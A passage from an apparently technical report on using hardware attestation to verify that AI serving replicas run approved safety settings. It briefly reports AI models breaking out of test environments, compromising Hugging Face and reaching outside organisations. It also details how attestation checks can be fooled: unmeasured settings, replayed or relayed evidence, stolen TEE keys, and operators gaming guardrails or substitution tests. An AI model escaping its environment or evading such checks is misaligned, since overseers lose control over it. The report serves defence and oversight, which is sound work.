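The verifier's own lists need the same care. Someone who could lower the minimum version from 8 to 6 could readmit the threshold of 0.90 without signing a new configuration, and someone who could revoke every current version could shut down the fleet. Meta builds some of its rules, including the trusted log key and the minimum firmware versions, into the phone's software, so changing the servers alone can't alter them.

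Urgent fixes can also be secret at first. Hardware and software vendors sometimes tell Meta about a vulnerability in confidence before making it public. Meta then installs the fix as soon as possible and releases the software to researchers later, usually within 90 days but sometimes after that. Apple publishes its images within 90 days of logging them or when the relevant update is available, whichever is sooner. Phones may therefore accept a new digest for weeks before outside researchers can examine the software it identifies.

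A model operator might have a similar reason to keep a new prompt or threshold secret during an attack. It could give an independent auditor the full configuration on the day of the change, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the digest until the danger had passed.

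## How can attestation pass when the settings are wrong?

Suppose a verifier checks a replica's evidence and finds a valid signature, the right nonce and only approved measurements. To conclude that the replica blocks prompts at 0.80, the verifier still has to assume four things:

- The measurements cover everything that can affect the settings.
- The evidence describes the replica as it is now.
- The evidence comes from the machine that will answer the request.
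- Nobody outside the hardware can produce a valid signature.

If any of these is false, a replica with a threshold of 0.99 can pass attestation. Auditors and researchers have found ways to make each one false, mostly in systems that companies built to protect private data.

### The audit of WhatsApp's system

Much of what is publicly known about incomplete measurements and old evidence comes from one audit. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing, the WhatsApp system described in the previous section, before its launch. According to Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, six consultants spent a combined 12 weeks on the work in February 2025. With the full source code and access to deployed machines, they looked for attacks by Meta employees with physical access to the servers, the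 same kind of attacker that a customer who doubts an operator's safety settings has to consider.

They found 28 issues. Meta had fixed most of them by the end of May:

| Outcome | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity | Informational | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly resolved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Left open | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total found | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

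Meta gave a reason for each issue it left open. Hess and colleagues name five of the high-severity issues as resolved, so the two that Meta only partly resolved must be among the other three: evidence that was not tied to Meta's own machines, software images that outsiders could not rebuild from source code, and GPU evidence that the language-model servers did not verify.

### Inputs that the measurement left out

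In the version of WhatsApp's Private Inference that Trail of Bits audited, each machine took its measurement before loading configuration files that contained environment variables. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that a malicious employee could have used such a variable to make the machine load extra code at startup. That code could have copied every message to another server, and the attestation evidence would still have been valid.

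Meta now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols such as dots and dashes in the variables, and the machine checks for variables known to be dangerous. This fix suits the privacy problem, but it would not protect a safety setting. A variable that raised the blocking threshold to 0.99 would pass, because that value contains only digits and a dot. To protect the threshold, an operator has to include its value in the measurement or have measured code compare it with the approved value.

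A less obvious gap was in the ACPI tables, which the host gives a virtual machine at startup to tell its operating system what devices are available. The measurement didn't cover these tables, so a malicious host could have described fake devices in them and used those devices to read and write memory that the TEE should protect. On a model server, a host with that access might change a setting from 0.80 to 0.99 after the loader had measured the approved file. Meta added a boot program that checks the tables' signatures, and tampering with the tables now changes the measurement.

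Edgeless Systems' Contrast, the coordinator system described earlier, turned out to have a related weakness a year later. ACPI tables can contain small programs that the Linux kernel runs. GitLab Advisory Database's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains that a host could use such a program to run code of its choice inside the confidential virtual machine. Trail of Bits had predicted that other TEE systems would probably repeat the flaws it found at Meta.

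### Claims that the hardware signs without checking

Signed evidence can contain false values. WhatsApp's software checked whether the AMD firmware had recent security patches, but it took the patch level from the firmware itself. An attacker who had taken over old, vulnerable firmware could have made it report a recent patch level, and researchers had already published ways to extract keys from older versions. The phone now compares the reported level with the certificate that AMD signed for the chip. It also enforces minimum patch levels written into WhatsApp's source code.

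Attestation can pass with the wrong safety settings if the serving program copies values into its evidence from a fixed line of text. If that line said "threshold 0.80", the hardware would sign it whatever threshold the classifier used. To prevent this, the loader has to read the reported value from the same place in memory as the classifier does.

### A valid report from the drifted replica

Suppose the fleet's replicas read their threshold from a file in outside storage, and measured boot ends with the serving program. The earlier toy hashes then give the same result for an approved replica and the drifted one:

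| Item | Register on an approved replica | Register on the drifted replica |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 971 | 971 |
| Serving program | 452 | 452 |
| Threshold file, not measured | 452 | 452 |
| Threshold in force | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The verifier expects the register to contain 452, so it accepts both replicas. Checking every second instead of every day would make no difference, because the register would contain 452 each time. A new nonce and a flawless TEE wouldn't help either.

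An operator can look for such gaps by changing one setting at a time on a test replica, through every route that can change it, and confirming that the verifier rejects the replica each time. If there are 30 settings and each can come from a file, an environment variable or a remote flag, this takes 90 tests, which a script can repeat for every new software version. Trail of Bits recommends this general approach, called negative testing, in which engineers deliberately supply bad inputs or make components misbehave. It believes that negative testing could have caught many of the issues in Meta's system.

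Such tests should also cover how the digest is computed. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings, including a low-severity one about digests that "do not preserve file structure". Suppose a digest covered the contents of two files but not which name belonged to which contents. If one file held a blocking threshold of 0.80 and the other held a threshold of 0.99 for alerting staff, somebody could swap the names and make the service block at 0.99 without changing the digest.

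Meta fixed that problem. Another low-severity finding was that the check of private items against the transparency log "may fail silently". Judging by Hess and colleagues' totals, Meta did not fix this one. The private items probably include system prompts, since Meta doesn't publish those, and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a second audit of the system, mentions hashes of prompts in the log. A silent failure may pose little risk to message privacy, but if an operator used the same mechanism for safety settings, such a failure could let a replica start with an unapproved prompt without alerting anyone.

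### Evidence from an earlier moment

Before the audit, the evidence that Meta's machines sent to phones contained neither a time nor a random number from the phone, so phones could not check how old it was. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its evidence and its keys for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. The attacker could then have set up a fake server anywhere and shown phones the same evidence indefinitely. Trail of Bits points out that stealing the keys of a single TLS session normally exposes only that session.

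Meta now includes in each report the random number that the phone sends at the start of a TLS connection, so a report saved from an earlier connection no longer passes.

Keylime's fixed nonce allowed a similar attack for a limited time. According to the advisory in GitHub's database, an attacker with administrator rights could collect an estimated 50 to 200 signed quotes before tampering with the machine. Keylime requires the clock reading in each quote to be later than the one before, so the attacker could use each quote only once. The quotes would still hide a compromise for 8 to 33 minutes. At 50 requests a second, a replica with the wrong threshold would answer between 24,000 and 99,000 requests in that time.

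The faulty versions of Keylime still contained the correct line of code, but someone had disabled it and put a constant underneath. The constant looks like a forgotten test value, the same kind of mistake that left a threshold of 0.99 on the drifted replica. Version 7.14.2 restored the random number by changing one line.

### Evidence from another machine

A nonce shows that the evidence is new, but not which machine produced it. This allows a relay attack. Suppose a cloud host runs replica A with a threshold of 0.80 and replica B with 0.99. When the router connects to B and sends a nonce, the host forwards the nonce to A and returns A's genuine evidence as if it came from B. The router finds a new signature, the right nonce and the approved digest, so it sends its requests to B.

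Designers try to prevent this by tying the evidence to the connection. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides exchange messages to agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS adds hardware evidence to the connection. Several systems produce this evidence during the handshake and include in it something from the connection, such as the server's public key.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed seven ways of doing this with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. For any piece of evidence *e* and secrets *x* and *y*, they tested this rule:

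client accepts *e* with secret *x*, and server produces *e* with secret *y* → *x* = *y*

If the rule holds, the client shares its secret with the machine that produced the evidence. In a successful relay attack, *x* and *y* differ because the client shares its secret with the attacker instead.

They tested the rule for three secrets that arise one after another in a connection:

1. The shared secret that both sides compute from their first messages.
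2. The key that encrypts the client's last handshake message.
3. The key that encrypts the client's data once the handshake is over.

Safety settings need the link to the data key, because that key protects the prompts. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, gives the results and names the systems that use each method:

| What the evidence includes | Strongest link achieved | Systems named |
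|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | None | Meta's Private Processing |
| Separate attestation nonce | None | |
| Early exporter | Shared secret | |
| Server's public key | None | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Shared secret | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | None | Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Shared secret | A draft internet standard |

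An early exporter is a value computed from the client's opening message. None of the seven methods links the evidence to the data key. Sardar proposes an eighth that links it to the handshake key, but suspects that no method used only during the handshake can link it to the data key, because the evidence is sent before that key exists.

The model covers connections in which only the server proves its identity, but not handshakes that start from a key both sides already share. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) mention ten more possible flaws that they have reported privately. They estimate the severity of these flaws at 6.3 to 9.8 out of 10, but nobody has confirmed those scores yet.

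### What a relay attack requires

The CVE Program's public catalogue of security flaws lists this weakness in Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI computing, as CVE-2026-33697 (*CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, 2026), with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Exploiting it is difficult because, according to the entry, the attacker must first extract the temporary private key of a TLS connection from the TEE, through physical access or by using information that leaks from the processor as it runs. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

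In the example with replicas A and B, A's evidence would contain A's public key. The host could forward that evidence but could not complete the connection as A without the matching private key.

The precondition is sometimes easier to meet than the catalogue entry suggests. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet note that the key could leak through a bug, or that someone outside the TEE might have supplied it when the server started. Many web services give all their servers the same private key so that any of them can answer for one address. If a model operator did this and tied its evidence to that key, anyone who could copy the key from the operator's deployment files could relay evidence without breaking into a TEE. Each server should therefore create its own key inside its TEE.

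Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast in July 2026 and rated the flaw 7.4. The same month, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable prototype, and the draft standard's authors withdrew the draft.

### Does Meta's nonce fix stop a relay?

Meta's fix stops an attacker from reusing old evidence, but apparently not from relaying new evidence. It is less clear how hard the relay would be, because the published accounts differ.

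Sardar classifies Meta's evidence as tied only to the TLS nonce, but Meta states in its white paper that the signed report also contains a hash of the machine's public key. If Sardar is right, an attacker between the phone and Meta's machine could forward the nonce, collect genuine evidence and present it with the attacker's own key, without stealing anything. The replay attack that Trail of Bits described supports Meta's description, because the attacker needed stolen TLS keys, which would have been unnecessary if the evidence had worked with any key. If Meta is right, its system resembles Contrast and Cocos AI in that a relay would need a private key from a genuine machine, but would succeed with that key despite the nonce.

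Sardar's timeline of vendors' responses, which runs to the end of July 2026, has no entry for Meta. In *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (2026), a set of slides, he claims that Meta's evidence isn't fresh because Meta uses the TLS nonce instead of a separate one for attestation. The slides don't explain why this would make the evidence stale. A random number from the phone is normally enough to reveal old evidence, and Trail of Bits considers the freshness issue resolved.

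Trail of Bits didn't report the relay attack, although its consultants had the source code. Sardar, Bu and colleagues argue that audits often miss such flaws because they don't include formal analysis. This seems plausible, since the attack depends on the order of messages in the protocol rather than on a mistake in any one line of code.

### Attestation after the handshake

The developers of Cocos AI accept the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina maintain that their protocol is secure as long as the private key stays inside the TEE, but agree that a design shouldn't depend on a single assumption. They plan to adopt Sardar's proposed method, which would tie the evidence to the handshake key, and later to explore attestation after the handshake.

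Sardar wants developers to switch now to attestation after the handshake, when the data key exists and the machine can include a value derived from the finished handshake in its evidence. In April 2026 he reported no known attacks on this approach, and he believes it can provide the strongest link. That belief has not yet been proved, so it is less well supported than the formal results against the existing designs. Trail of Bits had independently recommended a draft standard of this type when it described Meta's missing nonce.

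The approach would also suit safety settings because a replica could send new evidence over an open connection. A router could keep one connection to each replica all day and check the configuration digest every ten minutes. If evidence were sent only in the handshake, the router would have to reconnect for every check. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, one drawback is that the first data would flow before attestation finished. A router could avoid this by holding back prompts until the evidence had passed.

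*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) proposes that an operator instead attest each machine first, give a secret only to machines that pass, and then use that secret to set up the connections. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells software based on this pattern. He is right that the flaw lies in the protocol and not in the hardware. But the secret still has to reach the right machine, so the pattern also depends on keys staying inside the TEE. In the key-release designs described earlier, the key service encrypts the secret with a public key from the machine's evidence, and an attacker who had stolen the matching private key could read the secret too.

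### Physical attacks on TEEs

In October 2025, three groups of researchers published attacks on TEEs, each using a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The costs are the researchers' own figures for their equipment.

| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Protected memory on Intel SGX, and the startup measurement on AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 |
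| WireTap | Secrecy of the key that signs Intel SGX evidence | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Secrecy of keys inside Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including Intel signing keys | Under $1,000 |

SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to the newer DDR5. TEE.fail also used its results to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

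All three attacks require opening the server, so someone who can only send prompts over the internet can't use them. A cloud host or a company with its own servers could easily afford them.

An attacker who stole the signing key could sign evidence containing the approved digest and a new nonce while the real machine blocked at 0.99 or had no filter. A longer event log or more frequent checks wouldn't reveal this, because the attacker could forge the extra log entries and responses too.

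Intel and AMD answered that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. Hess and colleagues likewise write that SEV-SNP's threat model excludes memory tampering and other advanced physical attacks. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), an Ars Technica article, objects that the chipmakers don't state these exclusions prominently. It adds that many companies that use TEEs make false or misleading public claims about the protection. The security researcher HD Moore told the site that vendors keep selling the features for uses where attackers have broken them.

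The vendors' position also affects severity scores. Sardar's list gives no CVE number or score for WireTap or TEE.fail, and scores between 4.0 and 5.9 for Staleus, BreakFAST and Fabricked, three more recent attacks on confidential computing. Sardar concludes from the list that attested TLS, at 7.5, is one of the weakest parts of the field. The comparison is unfair because a physical attack that a vendor excludes from its threat model may get no score, however much damage it does.

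#### One stolen key can affect many machines

A verifier that accepts any genuine AMD or Intel chip must trust every such chip in the world. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes a diversion attack, in which an attacker with the signing key of one compromised machine redirects connections meant for another company's servers. The attacker could buy a server and take it apart at home, without entering the operator's data centre.

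Trail of Bits rated this problem as high severity because WhatsApp would have accepted evidence from machines that didn't belong to Meta. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines in an external log. For the fleet of 200, a similar list would cut the number of chips whose evidence the verifier accepts from millions to at most 200. The verifier also needs a reliable way to get the list, and participants in IETF discussions have asked how it would do so.

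A list doesn't help if the attacker has access to a machine that is on it. Hess and colleagues therefore recommend documenting who has had custody of each processor and fitting servers with seals that reveal tampering. They also suggest letting an outside party verify these measures, as Apple does by having an observer monitor its checks. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog that supports confidential computing in principle, argues that the hardware's root keys have a limited life. An operator should at least be able to remove a chip from the list within hours of learning that somebody has extracted that chip's key.

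### Which failures matter for which cause of drift?

The importance of each failure depends on who or what changed the threshold. These ratings are rough judgements:

| Cause of drift | Unmeasured setting | Old evidence | Another machine's evidence | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | High | Medium | Low | None |
| Insider | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Intruder | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
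| Host or customer with its own machines | High | Medium | High | High |

Every row lists unmeasured settings first because attestation can pass with wrong values even without a skilled attacker. Whether an engineer forgets an environment variable or a host deliberately sets one, the attestation evidence is the same and still valid.

Hardware attacks don't matter when the concern is mistakes, because opening a server and extracting a key is deliberate. Old evidence can hide a mistake if the router stores a verdict for too long. Evidence could also come from the wrong machine, though this is less likely. If a load balancer sends the request for evidence to replica A and the prompt to replica B, the effect is the same as in a relay attack. Tying the evidence to the connection prevents both.

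An insider usually has easier options than a physical attack, such as changing a remote flag that the measurement doesn't cover. The physical attack's rating would be higher for an employee who works in the data centre. An intruder who controls a replica's software can change the threshold in memory, and may also be able to steal the replica's private key and use it for a relay attack.

A host or customer who owns the machine can attempt all four. The unmeasured file is the first thing to fix, because a host that can edit it doesn't need a $50 device. Once the measurement covers every setting and each piece of evidence is tied to its connection, physical access becomes the main weakness. A customer who doubts the operator faces the same weakness, because the operator can open its own servers. That customer would need outside inspection of the machines as well as their signed evidence.

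## What do intact settings prove about safety?

Suppose an operator has fixed every weakness described so far. The measurements cover all the settings, the evidence is new and comes from the machines that answer requests, and all 200 replicas have the approved configuration digest. A customer might conclude that the service is safe, but that conclusion combines four separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can be false |
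|---|---|---|
| The replica loaded the approved settings | Measurements that match the reference values | A leftover variable sets the threshold to 0.99 |
| The filter ran on this answer | Signed evidence that links the filter to the answer | The answer took a route around the filter |
| The filter works | Tests of this filter with these settings | The filter misses half of all harmful prompts |
| The system is safe | Tests of the whole system, monitoring, and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable | The harm comes through something the filter never sees |

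A matching digest supports the claim about loading. The digest would match just as well if the approved filter were useless.

### Did the filter run on this answer?

A replica can load a filter and still return some answers without applying it. This happened when an internal flag switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for traffic from contractors. If the measured code applies the filter to every answer, evidence of what the replica loaded is enough in principle to show that its answers are filtered, but someone has to read the code to confirm that it applies the filter every time.

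Jin and colleagues built their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, to give users evidence about individual answers:

1. The developer publishes a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its configuration. The wrapper starts inside a TEE, which measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent. The agent's inputs, answers and calls to outside tools all pass through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail.
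3. The wrapper computes a hash of the user's input and the agent's answer. The TEE signs this hash together with the wrapper's measurement.
4. The user works out the expected measurement from the published code, hashes the input and the answer, and compares both results with the signed evidence.

They tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on Amazon's cloud with GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a small model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The other was Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. They then tampered with the system in three ways:

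| What they changed | What the user's check found | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | Wrong measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the evidence | Invalid signature | 100 of 100 |
| The answer shown to the user | Wrong hash | 100 of 100 |

Hashes and signatures should catch such changes every time, so these trials mainly confirm that the software performs its checks correctly. None of them tested whether an attacker could cause the guardrail to make wrong decisions.

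The largest slowdown in the 25% to 38% range mentioned earlier raised the average time to generate an answer in the content-safety test from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. The paper gives an average slowdown of 34%, but its four published figures average about 30%. Producing the evidence took 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5.

The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that would normally be enough for OpenClaw. Most of the difference comes from the machine's size, because Amazon's TEE has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. An operator whose service already needs large machines would probably see a much smaller increase.

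In the fleet of 200, a wrapper with a built-in threshold of 0.80 would let a user reject an answer from the drifted replica. This avoids the sampling problem because the evidence comes from whichever replica answered, but the user learns nothing about the other 199.

#### What the evidence leaves out

In the demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signed hash covers the answer but not the user's question. A dishonest developer could therefore take a signed answer such as "Yes, that dose is safe" from a conversation about one medicine and present it as the answer to a question about another. The full design prevents this by including the input in the hash.

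A more serious gap is that all the models ran outside the TEE. The wrapper sent the agent's and the guardrail's requests to outside services. It reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, which offers models from many independent providers. The measured code shows which service the wrapper contacts and what it requests, and the encrypted connection can confirm that the service is genuine, but neither shows which model produced the "safe" verdict. If a provider replaced Llama Guard with a cheaper model, every check in the table would still pass.

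Jin and colleagues disclose this and leave users to decide whether to trust the outside services. An operator that runs its classifiers on its own attested machines would not have this problem.

### Does the filter work?

The same experiments measured how often the guardrails were right. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 for unsafe items, meaning that it flagged 54% of them. Its precision was 0.59, so 41% of the items it flagged were harmless. The F1 score combines the two:

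F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

If 100 unsafe items reached this guardrail, about 46 would get through. The evidence for each would still be valid, because the guardrail ran. Loki did somewhat better, with an F1 score of 0.76 for false statements.

These figures are for one small filter on one dataset, so they don't measure how well a large company's classifiers work. But they show why Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

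Their design also gives a dishonest developer an advantage. Users can only work out the expected measurement if the guardrail is public, so the developer can test wording on a private copy until some gets through. A financial news agent, for instance, could give misleading advice and attach genuine evidence to it. The developer's agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts from the developer, and no executable code. They also want researchers to agree on which public guardrails are good enough, since most users can't judge this from the code.

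### Linking a test result to the served model

Test results support the claim that a filter or model works, but a customer also needs to know that the testers examined the version now in service. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to connect the two when the model's owner and the auditor don't trust each other:

1. The owner and the auditor each check evidence from a newly started TEE. The owner then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. Neither can see what the other has uploaded.
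2. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score. It publishes this statement in a transparency log.
3. The TEE that will serve the model retrieves the statement. It hashes the model it receives and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one.
4. With each answer, this second TEE signs a statement that links the model's hash, the user's prompt, the answer and the score.

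The questions should stay secret because an owner who knew them could train the model to do well on the test. The user doesn't need to see them either, but must trust the auditor to have chosen good ones.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, on 500 prompts from each of three tests: summaries of news articles, multiple-choice questions, and ToxicChat. The model gave toxic answers to 12 of the 500 ToxicChat prompts (2.4%) instead of refusing. With so few cases, the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be from 1.4% to 4.1%, and signing the result doesn't narrow that range.

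Amazon's TEE could not use a GPU, so the prototype was very slow:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor without a TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without a TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the ordinary processor without a TEE. With the TEE, the cost was about 48 times that of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a TEE with GPU support could reduce this to about five times.

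#### Testing one version and serving another

The researchers quantised the model (stored its numbers with fewer bits) to fit it into the TEE. In an optional step of their protocol, a TEE signs a statement that a compressed model came from a particular full one. The owner can then have the compressed version tested but serve the full one.

This evidence shows where the compressed model came from, but not that the two versions behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the full-precision model 58.9%, although they also differed in how much text they could process. Their rates of toxic answers were similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A customer who relies on the compressed model's score is therefore accepting an approximation, which may be closer for some tests than for others.

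A bigger limitation for safety settings is that the signed statement identifies the model but not the system prompt or a classifier's threshold. An operator could add the configuration digest to the statements in steps 2 and 4. A score obtained with a threshold of 0.80 would then apply only to replicas with the same digest, which would exclude the drifted replica.

#### Other properties that a TEE can sign

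Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* presents two systems that extend this approach to more of a model's history. Laminator handles small classifiers in Intel's older SGX. It can sign statements about the make-up of a training dataset, the data and settings used in training, a test score, or which model produced an answer. PAL*M does this for language models on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA GPU, and adds statements about fine-tuning, quantisation and whole conversations.

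Both systems have far less overhead than the prototype for Attestable Audits. Producing evidence of a test result in PAL*M added between 0.12% and about 10% to the running time. The operations with the most overhead, such as checking the make-up of a large dataset stored on disk, took up to 70% longer, but an operator needs to do them only once for each dataset. PAL*M's evidence for a conversation also includes a hash of the configuration used to produce the answers, and an operator could include safety settings in that configuration.

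### Does a test result still hold after a setting changes?

The answer depends on which setting changed and what the testers saved. Suppose they sent 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts through the input classifier and kept every score. With these invented results, they can calculate how any threshold would have performed:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
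| 0.75 | 870 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 850 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 700 | 1 |

Filling in this table requires no new test, because changing the threshold doesn't change the scores. If the operator lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75, the classifier still blocks everything it blocked before, so the old result for harmful prompts remains valid as a minimum, though the number of false alarms doubles.

If the threshold is raised to 0.99, by contrast, the saved scores show only that another 150 harmful prompts would reach the model. The testers would have to run those prompts to find out how the model would answer and whether the output classifier would stop the answers. The set of prompts may also be out of date. If the testers were looking for ways past a threshold of 0.80, they had no reason to record the many easier attacks that get through only at the higher threshold.

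A new system prompt changes the model's answers, so saved answers are no longer good evidence of what the model will do. The changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 show how large the effect can be. A minor wording correction may make no practical difference, but testers can't know that until they test it.

The configuration digest changes in all of these cases, so an operator can use the change as a signal that the old test result no longer applies automatically. Someone then has to repeat the tests or explain, as with the lower threshold, why part of the old result still holds.

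### From a working filter to a safe system

Even a filter that did well in tests with exactly these settings covers only part of the system. An agent may cause harm through a tool the filter doesn't monitor. An account on the exemption list may belong to the wrong person. Testers can only look for kinds of harm they have thought of, and attackers may find a method the tests didn't include.

Safety also depends on the environment. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, the models gained access to outside organisations because the test environment had an open internet connection. A digest of that environment might still have matched the approved one in every run.

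Evidence that a system is safe therefore has to come from many sources, including attacks by outside testers, records of past incidents and monitoring after release. Deciding whether the system is safe also requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which no measurement can supply. Attestation lets people check that all this evidence applies to the configuration now in use.

### Who chooses the approved values, and who can read them?

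Customers need to know who approved the values against which a machine's measurements are checked. For Prem's confidential AI models, the company's client software compares each machine's measurements with reference values from Trustbase, a signed collection of approved releases, so customers don't have to supply any values themselves. This is convenient and guards against a host that alters the software, but it doesn't protect a customer who doubts Prem's own choices.

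An independent auditor could approve the reference values instead, but would need to read the settings, which operators often prefer to keep secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a similar problem in public funding. An agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals has to keep its scoring rules secret, or applicants will tailor their proposals to the model. But a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency applied the same rules to everyone.

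In this proposal, a TEE signs a record of each evaluation. The record contains hashes of the original application and of the cleaned-up text the model received, measurements of the model and the scoring rules, the time, and the result. An independent auditor can use it to check whether the agency used the declared rules and whether anyone changed the score afterwards. Bicakci cautions that "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision."

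A hash of a secret prompt can show that the prompt stayed the same, but not what it contains. If a system prompt has the same hash on 1 March and 1 June, an outsider can conclude that the prompt was the same on both days. But it could have contained an instruction to ignore the model's safety rules both times. The same limit applies to Meta's private prompts in its WhatsApp system.

An auditor can close this gap by reading the prompt once and hashing it. Anyone who later sees the same digest knows that the replica loaded the text the auditor examined. They still have to trust the auditor's opinion of the text, but not the operator's description of it. Jin and colleagues avoid the need for an auditor by making the guardrail public, and accept that developers can then practise against it. Which approach is better depends on whether secrecy makes the guardrail much harder to beat.

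### TRACE, a proposed common format

Each of these systems records evidence in its own format. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, wants to replace these formats with a common one called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence). According to a press release from OPAQUE (2026), a TRACE record would show what software ran, which policies governed it, how sensitive the data was and which tools an agent used. The format would combine existing standards, including the RATS architecture and SPIFFE, and work with different cloud providers and chips.

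OPAQUE presented the idea in June 2026 and announced the specification on 25 August. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute are founding collaborators, and the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, will govern the standard. OPAQUE reports more than 135,000 downloads of the accompanying software in ten weeks, but this doesn't show how many services use it. OPAQUE and the chipmakers would benefit commercially if attestation became standard practice.

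A common format would let a customer who uses several AI services check them all with one program. A record of "policies" could include a safety configuration, but the press release doesn't mention classifiers or their thresholds.

OPAQUE explains why the industry needs TRACE by citing the evaluation in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and compromised Hugging Face. It also notes that OpenAI had intentionally reduced certain safeguards for that test. A signed record might have accurately shown that the models ran with the weaker safeguards OpenAI had approved. It could have helped investigators afterwards, but it would not have revealed beforehand that the remaining safeguards were inadequate.

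### Testing a service from outside

Most customers can't obtain attestation evidence, so researchers have looked for ways to tell from a service's answers alone what it is running. Most of this work aims to catch companies that charge for one model and secretly serve a cheaper one.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several existing methods for detecting whether a company has substituted a different model. Programs they trained to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is didn't work well, because a company can use the system prompt to make it give a false name. A statistical test did no better than chance when the compressed model wrote only a fifth of the answers. A dishonest company can also recognise well-known test questions and send those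 to the genuine model.

They found that the probabilities a model assigns to each token are more revealing, but many services don't publish them. They concluded that TEEs offer the most robust protection, if companies are willing to use them. On an NVIDIA GPU, a TEE reduced throughput by less than 3% when the server was busy and by about 15% when it handled one request at a time.

#### Newer tests

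Later methods work better. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary prompts to a service and generate 100 answers to each prompt with their own copy of the model. They rank the service's answer among their own by how unusual its wording is. If the service is running the same model in the same way, the ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 100.

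This test can detect a change in a safety setting. When the researchers secretly added a system prompt that encouraged the model to break its rules, the test's chance of detecting it was 86% to 90%, averaged over cases ranging from no affected requests to all of them. For models compressed to 8 bits, the average was only 5% to 13%. The researchers have not tried the test against a company that knows how it works.

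Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, point out that honest companies also run the same model in different ways. They examined services offering two open models through OpenRouter. Of the 36 they could classify, 10 used heavily compressed weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the customer's temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are. Such differences could also affect Proof-of-Guardrail, which ran its models through outside services, including OpenRouter.

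The test in *API-TAIL* first adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, then counts the individual answers that still look unusual. It needs 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and it rarely flagged an honest service. Under the same conditions, an adapted version of Zhu and colleagues' test detected nothing. But the *API-TAIL* test almost never detected the substitution in one set-up, where an older release of the same model gave long answers.

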